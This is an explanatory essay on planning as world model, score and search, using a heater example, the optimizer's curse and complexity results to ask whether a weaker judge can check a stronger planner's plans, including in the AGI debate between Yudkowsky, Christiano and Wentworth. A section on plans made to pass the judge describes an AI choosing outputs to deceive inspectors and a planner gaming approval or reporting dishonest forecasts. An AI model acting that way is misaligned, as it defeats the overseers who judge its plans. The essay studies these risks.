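# World modeling and search in planning: which is the hard part, and what that means for judging plans

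## How planning divides into a world model, a score and a search

Planning means choosing actions by predicting what they would lead to. A driver comparing two routes does this, and so does the software that runs an office block's boilers. In artificial intelligence, planning goes back to the late 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs. Engineers in the oil and chemical industries began planning in a similar way in the 1970s, because their plants reacted so slowly that controllers had to look ahead.

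In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to any of a set of goal states. *Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) gives the textbook version, in which the starting state is known, a rule fixes the next state for every action, and each action has a cost. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. Most real problems are messier. The starting state may be uncertain, the same action may have different results at different times, and often the best anyone can do is end up near the goal.

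The planner is the person or system that produces a plan. Often a separate person or system, the judge, has to decide whether the plan is good enough to carry out, as when a board approves a budget or an engineer signs off a flight path.

A planner combines a world model, a score and a search. The world model predicts the outcome of actions. It can be a rule book, as in chess, or a set of equations, a simulator, a trained neural network, or a person's understanding of how things work. The score is a number that rates each predicted outcome, called cost, value or objective depending on the field. The search proposes candidate plans and keeps those with the best score. In their survey *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the world model descriptive and the part that chooses normative. They warn that anyone who fails to separate the two cannot tell whether a failure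 came from wrong predictions or from a wrong objective or search.

The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the world model predicts during planning. It sets how far into the future the score can reach and how many plans there are. With K options at each of N steps, there are K<sup>N</sup> possible sequences (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*), so each extra step multiplies the number by K.

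### A heater and 64 plans

A house is at 20 °C, and it is 0 °C outside. The owner is leaving for six hours. The heater can be either on or off in each hour, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible plans.

The world model is a heat-loss rate. Every hour the house loses 20% of the difference between indoors and outdoors, and an hour of heating adds 5 degrees:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t - 0.2\,(T_t - T_{out}) + 5u_t$$

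Here $u_t$ is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. This equation is similar to but coarser than the one-room equation that Schilt, Meister and Schuetz (2026) used to control the heating of a simulated house in Zurich in *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control*. Their equation also has a term for sunshine.

The score is one point for every hour of heating plus one point for every degree below 20 when the owner walks in. A lower score is better.

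Of the 20 degrees at the start, 5.24 remain after six hours. Heating in the last hour adds its full 5 degrees. Heating in the fifth hour adds 4, since a fifth of it leaks away, and heating in the fourth and third hours adds 3.2 and 2.56. The total is 20.00, so the plan that heats only in the last four hours brings the house back to 20 °C at a cost of 4. Each of the other 63 plans costs more.

### Searching when there are too many plans to try

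A computer can check 64 plans instantly. But the controller in the study by Schilt and colleagues looked twelve hours ahead in ten-minute steps, and an on/off heater on that schedule would have 2<sup>72</sup> possible plans, nearly five sextillion, which is too many to try them all. Two families of search are common instead.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random plans, runs each through the world model, scores the predicted outcomes, and keeps the few best. Then it adjusts the distribution it draws from so that the next batch resembles those few, and repeats. For the heater, the distribution could be six probabilities, one for each hour, all starting at one half. If the best plans of the first batch all heat in hours five and six, the probabilities for those hours go up, and almost all plans in the second batch heat then. The usual version handles continuous actions, such as a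 robot's movements. It draws each action from a bell curve, and the final plan is the mean of the last curves. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard configuration for planning from camera images, with 300 sampled plans per round, 30 rounds, and the ten best kept each time. That takes 9,000 runs of the world model for one plan, a number called the search budget. The budget varies widely between methods, and the trained search in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses only nine runs.

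The sampling can narrow onto a mediocre plan if the early batches miss the region where the good plans are. *LeWorldModel* (2026) also notes that the method gets harder to use as the number of possible actions grows.

Tree search builds plans one action at a time. The present state is the root, each possible action is a branch to a new state, and each of those branches again. For the heater, the full tree has 64 tips, and a good search avoids visiting most of them. Once it has found the plan that costs 4, it can drop every branch that has already used five hours of heating, because adding actions never lowers a plan's cost. It can also estimate roughly how far each state is from the goal and follow the most promising states first, as a person driving from Los Angeles to New York ignores the roads to Mexico. Monte Carlo tree search, a well-known variant, goes down the tree to a promising or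 little-explored state, adds a new branch there, simulates a future from it, and passes the result back up. The value of each action becomes an average over many such futures.

The estimate of remaining distance is a kind of score, but it also affects how much search is needed, so score and search are not fully separate. Geffner points out that with a perfect estimate, a tree search goes straight to the goal without having to explore alternatives. A planner can therefore avoid a hard search by using a better score, if one can be found.

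### A short search against a wrong heat-loss rate

Now break the heater's planner in two different ways.

A search with the exact model might try only four plans: never heat, always heat, heat for the first two hours, or heat for the last three. The model predicts all four correctly, and heating for the last three hours has the lowest score. The owner comes home to 17.4 °C, and the score is 3 hours of heating plus 2.56 missing degrees, or 5.56.

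A planner that tries all 64 plans can still choose badly if its model uses a heat-loss rate of 10% instead of 20%. With the 10% rate, two hours of heating at the end look sufficient, with a predicted temperature of 20.1 °C and a predicted cost of 2. In the real house, the temperature is 14.2 °C and the cost is 7.76. The rate is easy to get wrong. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (Raisch, Germann et al., 2026) explains that engineers have to estimate such rates from measured temperatures, and that the usual fitting procedures often settle on a wrong answer when they start from a bad guess.

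These are the two basic ways a planner can fail. The four-plan search is a search failure, because the score would have ranked the four-hour plan first but the search never tried it. The wrong heat-loss rate causes a scoring failure, in which the score, computed on predicted outcomes, ranks a bad plan above a good one. The four-hour plan was among the 64 tried, but it lost to a plan with a predicted cost of 2. To tell the two failures apart, Jia and colleagues take a plan known to work and score it with the planner's own model. If it beats every plan the search tried, the failure is a search failure. Otherwise, it is a scoring failure.

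An error in the model matters only if it changes the choice, though. If the assumed rate had been 21%, every predicted temperature would have been wrong, but the full search would still have picked the same four hours. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) gives an example of two simulated world models whose total errors agree to within 1% but whose success rates differ by 60 percentage points.

### Planning again after every step

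So far the planner has made one plan and carried it out without checking the results. In practice most controllers use model predictive control (MPC), which *Review on model predictive control* (Schwenzer, Ay and colleagues, 2021) describes as a loop. The controller measures the present state, uses the model to predict what different sequences of actions would do up to the horizon, and picks the sequence with the best score. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan. Forecasts of the near future tend to be better than forecasts of the distant future, so it helps to act on the near part and replan the rest with new information.

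The house with the 10% heat-loss rate shows how replanning from measurements helps. The first plan is to heat in hours five and six, so the heater stays off in hour one. The model predicted 18 °C at the end of that hour, but the thermometer reads 16. Starting from 16 °C, two hours of heating are too few even under the model's wrong rate, so the new plan has three. If the controller always breaks ties in favour of heating later, it ends up heating in hours four to six, and the cost is 5.56 instead of 7.76. The model's rate is still wrong, but replanning has removed more than half of the extra cost it caused.

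Planning can fail because the horizon is too short, even with a perfect model and a complete search. Suppose the controller knows the exact rate and checks every possible sequence, but looks only three hours ahead. Until the end of hour three, the owner's return lies beyond the horizon, so heating loses points without any benefit and the heater stays off. The controller then heats for the last three hours, but it has started an hour too late and again loses 5.56 points. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports the same problem with simulated robots, whose success rate fell from 92% to 41% under perfect prediction once the target moved well past the end of the horizon.

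### The swap test

It is hard to tell from a planner's success rate which part limits its performance, because a wide search can compensate for a poor score. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that after a wide search, the candidate with the best score succeeded about as often as one drawn at random from the final batch.

The more direct approach, called a swap test here, is to replace or improve one part and keep the rest fixed. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a planner's trained world model with the real dynamics of the simulated environment and kept the score, search budget and replanning schedule the same. If the planner still fails, inaccurate predictions cannot be the whole explanation.

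For the heater, planned once and without the MPC loop, all the swaps fit in a small table. The entries are real costs.

| | 4 plans tried | all 64 plans tried |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed heat loss 10% (wrong) | 5.56 | 7.76 |
| Assumed heat loss 20% (exact) | 5.56 | 4.00 |

In this example, the benefit of an exact model depends on the search budget. With the short search (top left), replacing the wrong rate with the exact model changes nothing, because the best of the four plans is the same under both rates. With the longer search (top right), the same change cuts the cost by 3.76 points, or nearly half. Both results are correct, but an experimenter who tried only the short search would conclude that prediction doesn't matter, and one who tried only the longer search would conclude that it is the whole problem.

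The top row is also odd because more search makes the result worse. With four plans to choose from, the search happens to find a tolerable one despite the wrong model. With 64, it finds the plan whose score the wrong rate inflates most. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the best-scoring of many options tends to have a score that is too high.

The diagnosis by Jia and colleagues has the same problem in the top left corner. Under the wrong rate, the known good plan has a predicted cost of 4 and the chosen plan a predicted cost of 3, so the label is "scoring failure", but a better model alone would not help. They write that a scoring label does not rule out that the search also missed a solution, and that a search label does not mean a larger search will find one.

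The score matters just as much. If the owner hardly minds the cold, and a missing degree counts for a tenth of a point, then never heating is the best plan under either rate. That plan is among the four, and no swap in the table makes any difference. Changing the score can also have unintended effects. Schilt and colleagues ran their simulated house with two scores and everything else equal, one penalising heating power and the other departures from the desired temperature. The controller that penalised heating power used more heat, 603 kWh against 590, probably because its score squared the power and so penalised short bursts more than long, steady heating.

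A swap test can rule out an explanation only for the planner, budget, horizon and score it used. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which covered two tasks. A swap test also requires a better component to swap in, which is easy to get in a simulator and much harder to get in a real house or a national economy.

In the fields where people and machines plan, the hardest part may be predicting outcomes, scoring them or finding a good plan. Which one it is matters to anyone who must approve a plan they didn't make. A plan that was hard to find may still be easy to check, but if its outcome is hard to predict, the judge may find predicting it as hard as the planner did.

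## The claim that a judge must predict as well as the planner

A well-known version of this claim appears in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list gives reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Points 28, 29, 30 and 36 are about whether people could check the plans of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people can.

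Point 28 is that people can't foresee everything an AGI might do, because it will search through options they never consider. Point 29 is that the consequences of an AGI's plan depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky concludes that people cannot inspect an AGI's output and tell whether the consequences will be good. Point 30 applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, a single act large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people can't already carry out such an act, then an AGI that can must know something about the world that they don't, and their own knowledge won't be enough to trace all the results of its plan. In point 36's analogy, people in the thirteenth century could see the full design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard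 of.

There are two arguments here. The search argument, which makes up most of point 28, is that the planner looks at options the judge would never think of. The knowledge argument, in points 29, 30 and 36, is that the planner knows regularities of the world that the judge doesn't.

If a planner is better only at search, a judge has little trouble checking its plans. In the heater example, suppose the owner has thought of only four plans while a computer has tried all 64, both with the exact heat-loss rate. The computer proposes heating in the last four hours. The owner would never have thought of this plan but can check it with six lines of arithmetic, one for each hour, which give 20 °C. The owner still can't tell whether a better plan exists, but a judge only has to decide whether this one is good enough to carry out.

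The knowledge argument is a much bigger problem. Suppose the owner has also tried all 64 plans, but with the wrong heat-loss rate of 10%. At that rate, the four-hour plan would end with the house at 27.8 °C, so the owner rejects it as a waste of heating. If somebody then proposes heating for only the last two hours, the owner approves and comes home to a cold house. More search wouldn't help, because the owner has already tried every plan.

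So it matters what kind of advantage a very capable AI would have over people. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky is wildly overconfident that AI systems will understand many things that people don't. They might understand about the same things slightly better, or even less well, and owe their advantage to much faster thinking. Faster thinking mostly lets an AI search more, at least at first, and a judge can cope with more search.

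### Is checking easier than making?

Christiano also disputes the conclusion directly, writing that in almost every field of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation". Asked for examples, he said that it's easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to see that quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to come up with the theory. It's also much easier to test a graphics chip than to build one.

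In most of these examples the judge can run the thing or look at existing evidence, but someone judging a plan has to decide before there are any results. The example closest to judging a plan is a chip that exists only as a design. Christiano thinks checking is almost certainly easier there too, though he has less first-hand experience with that case.

In the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that people who find it obvious that checking is easier than solving tend to think of equations and passwords. Those belong to a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the solutions are to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can do that in one line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936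 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

Christiano answers in the discussion under the post that a judge doesn't have to accept the hard cases. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall and somebody brings one that is 6.0000001 inches, the judge can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a judge can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another reply mentions numbers made by multiplying two large primes, which are easy to make and very hard for a stranger to recognise. But whoever made the number can hand over the two primes, and then the check is mostly one multiplication. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, also supports Christiano's side with a proof that finding true statements about programs is harder than checking given ones.

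A planner who wants approval can therefore choose an easily checked plan and explain why it works. The drawback is that the judge rejects good plans that are hard to check. Yudkowsky thinks this drawback is too serious, because in his view no plan is both powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe and simple enough for people to check. Whether he is right depends on which plans exist, not on the halting problem.

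Wentworth's better argument is that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, and a judge without expertise doesn't know that either. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he applies this to the things in his own house. If he picked a random one, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he'd usually find that it was bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, he sat for years at a desk with the screen at an awkward height, adjusting his neck without thinking about it, and only later worked out why it hurt.

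Wentworth says that he couldn't write down a test for which refrigerator is best for him, even with a perfect simulation of himself, because he doesn't know his own long-term values well enough. Better predictions wouldn't give him a way to score the refrigerators, whereas the judge of the desk was missing part of the world model, the link between screen height and neck pain.

One reply under Wentworth's post is that Christiano claimed checking is easier than making, whereas Wentworth attacks the claim that checking is easy. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is still much better than one the buyer could build. This seems right about refrigerators, but it's less reassuring about dangerous plans, where the alternative to approving a flawed plan may be to do nothing. Wentworth answers that if even one property of an AI system is both hard to check and necessary for survival, people can't safely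 hand over the work of making that system safe. Even if checking a plan is easier than making one, it may still be too hard for a judge with limited means.

### How good a model does it take to judge one plan?

Christiano and Wentworth argued mostly from examples. There are also some mathematical results on how good a model must be to judge a plan, and up to a point they support the view that a judge can predict less well than the planner.

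The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows. Take a policy, which is a plan that can react: a rule that gives an action for every state. Run it once in the real world and once in a model. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The policy's value is the expected sum of these shrinking rewards. It can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is also roughly the number of steps that matter. The lemma limits the gap between the real value $V$ and the predicted value $\hat V$:

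$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the model's largest error about a reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is its largest error about what happens next, summed over all possible next states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of errors about what happens next grows with the square of the horizon, which makes them much worse than errors about rewards.

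Suppose a model gets all the rewards right but puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at every step, so that $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02. If about ten steps matter ($\gamma = 0.9$), the predicted value is off by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. If about a hundred steps matter ($\gamma = 0.99$), the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee. The lemma's bound is too loose in the second case because it counts the same lost probability several times. Lobel and Parr worked out the exact worst case, which is 0.83 for ten steps and about 50 for a hundred. So a model that is 99% right at every step can misjudge a long plan's value by about half the maximum.

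These limits use the model's largest error anywhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a more helpful one, in which the error in a policy's predicted value depends only on the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy visits. The inequality holds for any two models, so we can swap the real world and the model and average the error over the states and actions that the model predicts the policy will visit. This helps a judge, who knows where the model predicts the plan will go but not yet where it will really go.

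In the heater example, a model can be accurate enough for the owner to judge one plan but not for a planner to choose among all 64. Suppose the model has the exact heat-loss rate up to 20.5 °C but wrongly predicts no heat loss above that. The plan that heats in the last four hours keeps the house between 12.8 and 20 °C, so the model correctly gives it a cost of 4. But a planner that searches all 64 plans with the same model chooses to heat for the first hour only, because the model predicts that the house will reach 21 °C and stay there, at a cost of 1. In the real house, the temperature falls to 6.9 °C and the cost is 14.12.

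Lobel and Parr also show that a planner that picks the best-looking policy in a wrong model can lose up to twice the error on a single policy, because the model may underrate the best policy and also overrate the one the planner picks. With the 10% heat-loss rate, the loss came entirely from overrating the chosen plan, since the model scored the best plan correctly.

The factor of two matters less than where the model has to be right. To judge one plan, it has to be right only along that plan's path, but to choose well, it must not overrate any bad candidate, and nobody knows in advance which one the search will turn up. Underrating bad plans does no harm. Dann and colleagues give the example of a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial step, which an optimizer can learn to visit again and again. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting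 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the result "planner overfitting". To reduce it, Dann and colleagues train the model against an opponent that looks for the policy with the largest gap between real and predicted value. In simulated control tasks, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered for planning by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

A judge only has to predict the parts of the path that affect a plan's value. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static does badly on the usual measures of prediction but gets the value of every policy exactly right. Yudkowsky's point 30 is about working out all the results of a plan, which is more than a judge needs if the judge knows which results matter. Wentworth's sore neck example shows that a judge may not know this. Knowing it is also harder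 for someone who wants to rule out a catastrophe, since a catastrophe could happen in many ways.

### The best of many plans looks too good

James Smith and Robert Winkler, decision analysts at Duke University, quantify the difference between judging and choosing in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimate of each option's value has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85, so a person who picks it expects 0.85 and gets 0. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest tends to select the one with the largest overestimate.

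The effect grows with the number of options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values for small numbers of options and formulas for large ones, and Max Grossmann calculated the value for 1,000 options.

| Equally good plans to choose from | How much too good the best one looks, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
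| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 10 billion | 6.4 |

The growth is slow if errors follow a bell curve, where huge errors are extremely rare. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 adds only 1.4 standard deviations, and even with ten billion plans the total stays below seven. But the heater model that goes wrong above 20.5 °C has one huge error in one region, and a search of only 64 plans found it.

Real plans aren't all equally good, which makes the curse milder. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their figures because a mistake in their simulation had made the curse fade too quickly. In the corrected table, if the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the chooser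 picks the best option 98% of the time.

The curse affects the estimates used to choose the plan. Suppose a planner picks the best-looking of 100 equally good plans and shows it to a judge whose errors are independent of the planner's. On average, the planner overestimates the plan by about 2.5 standard deviations of its own error. The judge's estimate is right on average, even if the judge's errors are twice as large, because the planner's choice didn't depend on them. So a judge who predicts worse than the planner can still correct the planner's optimism.

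That only works if the judge makes different mistakes. A judge who uses the planner's model overrates the plan by 2.5 standard deviations, just as the planner does. If the judge's errors correlate with the planner's at 0.5, the judge overrates the chosen plan by about 1.25 of the judge's own standard deviations. Two engineers who trained at the same school, or two AI systems that learned from the same text, may well share many errors.

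Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy for the chooser, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. The chooser starts from a belief about how good such plans usually are and pulls every estimate towards it, more strongly for noisier estimates. If the true values of plans have variance $v$ and the errors have variance $s^2$, the chooser should keep a fraction $v/(v+s^2)$ of each estimate's distance from the average plan. When the variances are equal, that fraction is half. When all the plans are equally good, $v$ is zero, and the chooser should ignore the estimates. The chooser can do this without better predictions, but must know how bad the predictions are and how such plans usually turn out.

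### Plans made to pass the judge

The judge in the last example had an advantage because the planner ignored the judge's errors. A planner can remove that advantage without lying. Suppose it has many equally mediocre plans, and the judge approves only plans that look better than these really are by at least two standard deviations of its error. Each plan has a 2.3% chance of approval. But if the planner submits a different plan after every rejection, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan is approved is 21% after ten tries and 90% after a hundred. The approved plan is no better than the others. A planner that can predict the judge's reactions could test the hundred plans privately and submit only one that it expects the judge to approve.

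Smith and Winkler's remedy helps against this when the planner only wants approval, because the judge can discount for the number of tries. It fails against a planner that wants the judge to approve a bad plan, because that planner picks bad plans that look good, and the judge's beliefs about how good plans usually are no longer fit the plans it receives. Yudkowsky raises this worry in point 31 of his list, where he argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people who inspect them.

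Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how bad this is, mostly in the discussion of Wentworth's post. Christiano points out that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answers that they catch only some of it, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a scientific paper if the penalty for missing an error were death. He adds that writing a secure program takes less effort than confirming that an existing one has no holes. Christiano agrees about software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to look everywhere.

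But Christiano thinks that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegating work to AI possible. He also thinks that a flaw is easy to recognise once somebody points it out, so a judge could have other AI systems look for flaws and check only what they report. He cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had explained them. A similar case in mathematics involved no deception. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Percy Heawood then drew a map on which Kempe's method failed, and confirming the flaw took little work.

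Wentworth objects that if people can't recognise some flaws even when somebody points them out, they also wouldn't recognise them as counterexamples to Christiano's view, so the lack of known counterexamples proves little. He thinks the unreliability of juries is some evidence that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer's reasoning is wrong. Christiano replies that in some areas the truth eventually comes out. For example, somebody who claims to have found a hole in a program can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows the explanation. Another participant notes that the method itself has a gap, because fixing one flaw after another never shows the judge that none are left.

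Christiano's approach looks strong for software, which people can attack in a test environment before they rely on it. It's weaker for plans that nobody can try out first. A critic who warns that a plan will cause a recession has only made another prediction, which the judge must weigh against the planner's. The critic makes it much easier to search for flaws, but the judge still needs some knowledge of the world to decide who is right.

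### A weaker judge with a second opinion

The following made-up numbers illustrate how much a weaker judge's own forecast can be worth. In this example, the outcomes of plans have a variance of 1, and the planner's forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, while the judge's has a correlation of 0.5. Each forecast is the true outcome plus an error, all of these quantities are normally distributed, and the two errors are independent. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a forecast explains, so the planner's forecast explains 64% and leaves a variance of 0.36 unexplained, while the judge's explains 25% and leaves 0.75.

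If the judge combines the two forecasts in the best way, with $r_P$ and $r_J$ for the two correlations, the variance that remains is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{r_P^2}{1-r_P^2} + \dfrac{r_J^2}{1-r_J^2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1.78 + 0.33} = 0.32$$

So the weaker judge adds a little, reducing the unexplained variance by about a tenth, from 0.36 to 0.32. Almost all of what the judge knows about the plan comes from the planner, and the best combination gives the planner's forecast more than five times as much weight as the judge's.

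This works only if the planner reports its forecast honestly. If the judge can't trust the report and has to ignore it, the unexplained variance is 0.75, more than twice as much as with an honest report. A judge who trusts a dishonest report does even worse. Suppose the planner gives every plan the same forecast, two standard deviations above the average outcome, and the judge combines it with the judge's own forecast using the weights that would be right for an honest planner. The judge's average squared error is then 2.14, compared with 1 for somebody who knew nothing and always predicted the average outcome.

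The figure of 0.75 is also optimistic if the planner knows the judge's blind spots and exploits them. If it doesn't, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 can still reject many bad plans, even if it can't believe anything the planner says. But that judge would need a correlation of 0.8, the same as the planner's, to be as certain about a plan as the planner is. The claim that a judge must predict as well as the planner is literally true when the judge can't believe the planner and must be as certain as it is.

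## Logistics puzzles with fully stated rules

In the heater example, a wrong heat-loss rate made the planner choose a plan that left the house cold. This kind of error can't happen in classical planning, a branch of AI in which every problem comes with a complete list of facts, actions and effects. In STRIPS, a planning language from the late 1960s that Geffner describes, every action has three lists: the facts that must hold before it, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Researchers now mostly use a descendant of STRIPS, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

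*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. The truck can drive from one city to another only if it is in the first and the two are connected. Driving to London makes "the truck is in London" true and "the truck is in Paris" false. The score is also simple, since a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't. Because a classical planner's predictions and score are exact, running out of time on a solvable puzzle is a search failure.

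### Checking a plan for three blocks

Blocks B and C stand on a table, and block A sits on B. The goal is a tower with A at the bottom, C in the middle and B on top. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives the usual rules. A robot hand can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can hold only one at a time and can't take a block that has another on top.

| Action | What must hold first | Result |
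|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | A is on B, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | A in the hand, B and C on the table |
| Put A down | A is in the hand | All three on the table |
| Pick up C | C is on the table, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| Stack C on A | C is in the hand, nothing is on A | C on A, B on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, the hand is empty | B in the hand, C on A |
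| Stack B on C | B is in the hand, nothing is on C | B on C, C on A |

A judge can check this plan by looking up 14 conditions and then the two facts that make up the goal, without knowing how anyone found the plan.

Finding the plan takes more thought. Putting C on A first meets part of the goal but leaves B at the bottom of the tower, so the planner has to undo the move to get B out. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a planner can try them all, but ten blocks have almost 59 million.

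VAL, a program that checks plans for PDDL problems, works through a plan in the same way. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). If a plan tells the hand to pick up B while A is still on B, VAL rejects the plan and can suggest a repair. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar checker that gives no partial credit. Every line must be a proper action, each action's conditions must hold when its turn comes, and the goal must hold at the end.

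Some rules make a plan harder to check even when they involve no randomness. Suppose a battery must never fall below a minimum charge. If the charge falls at a constant rate, VAL only has to check both ends of the interval. If it follows a curve, VAL has to find every point where the curve might cross the minimum. Howey and colleagues had to restrict the equations the rules can contain because they couldn't otherwise guarantee an answer.

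### How hard is it to find a plan?

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes.

Time is the obstacle to deciding whether a plan exists. To check whether some plan of up to a million steps leads from one state to another, Bylander's method tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half the same way. After about 20 halvings, only single actions remain. The computer has to remember only about 20 states at once, but it may have to try an astronomical number of combinations. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has just two conditions and two effects.

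Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, but plans can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, 20 discs need at least 1,048,575 moves. The puzzle's description fits on a page, but the judge has to check over a million moves, each trivial.

Planners can often avoid the worst case. Block stacking is easy if any plan will do, since the planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. Geffner explains that for harder puzzles, modern planners automatically simplify the problem and use the solution to estimate the remaining distance. A common simplification is to pretend that actions never make anything false. Bylander showed that such problems are quick to solve if the conditions also only require facts to be true. In the three-block puzzle, the simplified version needs five actions instead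 of six, because the hand never has to put A down before it picks up C.

The quick check with VAL confirms only that a plan works. A planner may also claim that its plan is the shortest, and Bylander notes that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard even for block stacking, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Or a planner may claim that no plan exists, for example that no sequence of actions lets an attacker into a computer network. The judge then has no plan to run through VAL and may have to repeat the whole search.

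### Plans that depend on chance

Once actions have uncertain effects, the judge has to work out how likely a plan is to succeed. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, illustrate this with a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building a castle succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. If the plan is to dig twice and then build, there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the chance of a castle is

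$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=0.4375$$

This is easy because the beach has only four possible states: moat or no moat, castle or no castle. But 100 true-or-false facts allow up to 2<sup>100</sup> states. Geffner calculates that a computer that checked ten million states a second would need about four million billion years to get through them all. The judge has to follow only one path through these states if the plan involves no chance. If it does, the plan may lead to any of a huge number of states, and the judge has to add up the probabilities of all the paths that reach the goal.

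Littman and colleagues worked out how hard this is when the rules are compact, meaning they describe states through facts instead of listing every state. The right-hand column below covers plans no larger than the puzzle's description.

| Type of plan | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a good plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no chance | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed sequence, with chance | PP-complete | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete |
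| Plan with loops, with or without chance | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check in reasonable time. PP contains questions such as whether more than half of the possible results of a long series of coin flips count as a success. NP<sup>PP</sup> contains the problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP calculation.

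NP is contained in PP, so checking a plan that depends on chance is at least as hard as finding a short plan in a puzzle without chance. Checking is therefore no longer easy, though finding a plan still looks harder. If plans can contain loops, finding and checking are equally hard. A short instruction like "repeat until done" can run for an exponentially long time, and the judge may have no quicker way to see where it ends than running it.

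These results are about exact answers in the worst case, but an approximate answer would be enough for most judges. Littman and colleagues point out that a computer can easily generate a random next state using the probabilities in the rules. A judge can therefore simulate the whole plan many times and count the successes. After 10,000 runs, the estimate lies within one percentage point of the true probability about 95% of the time, however many states there are.

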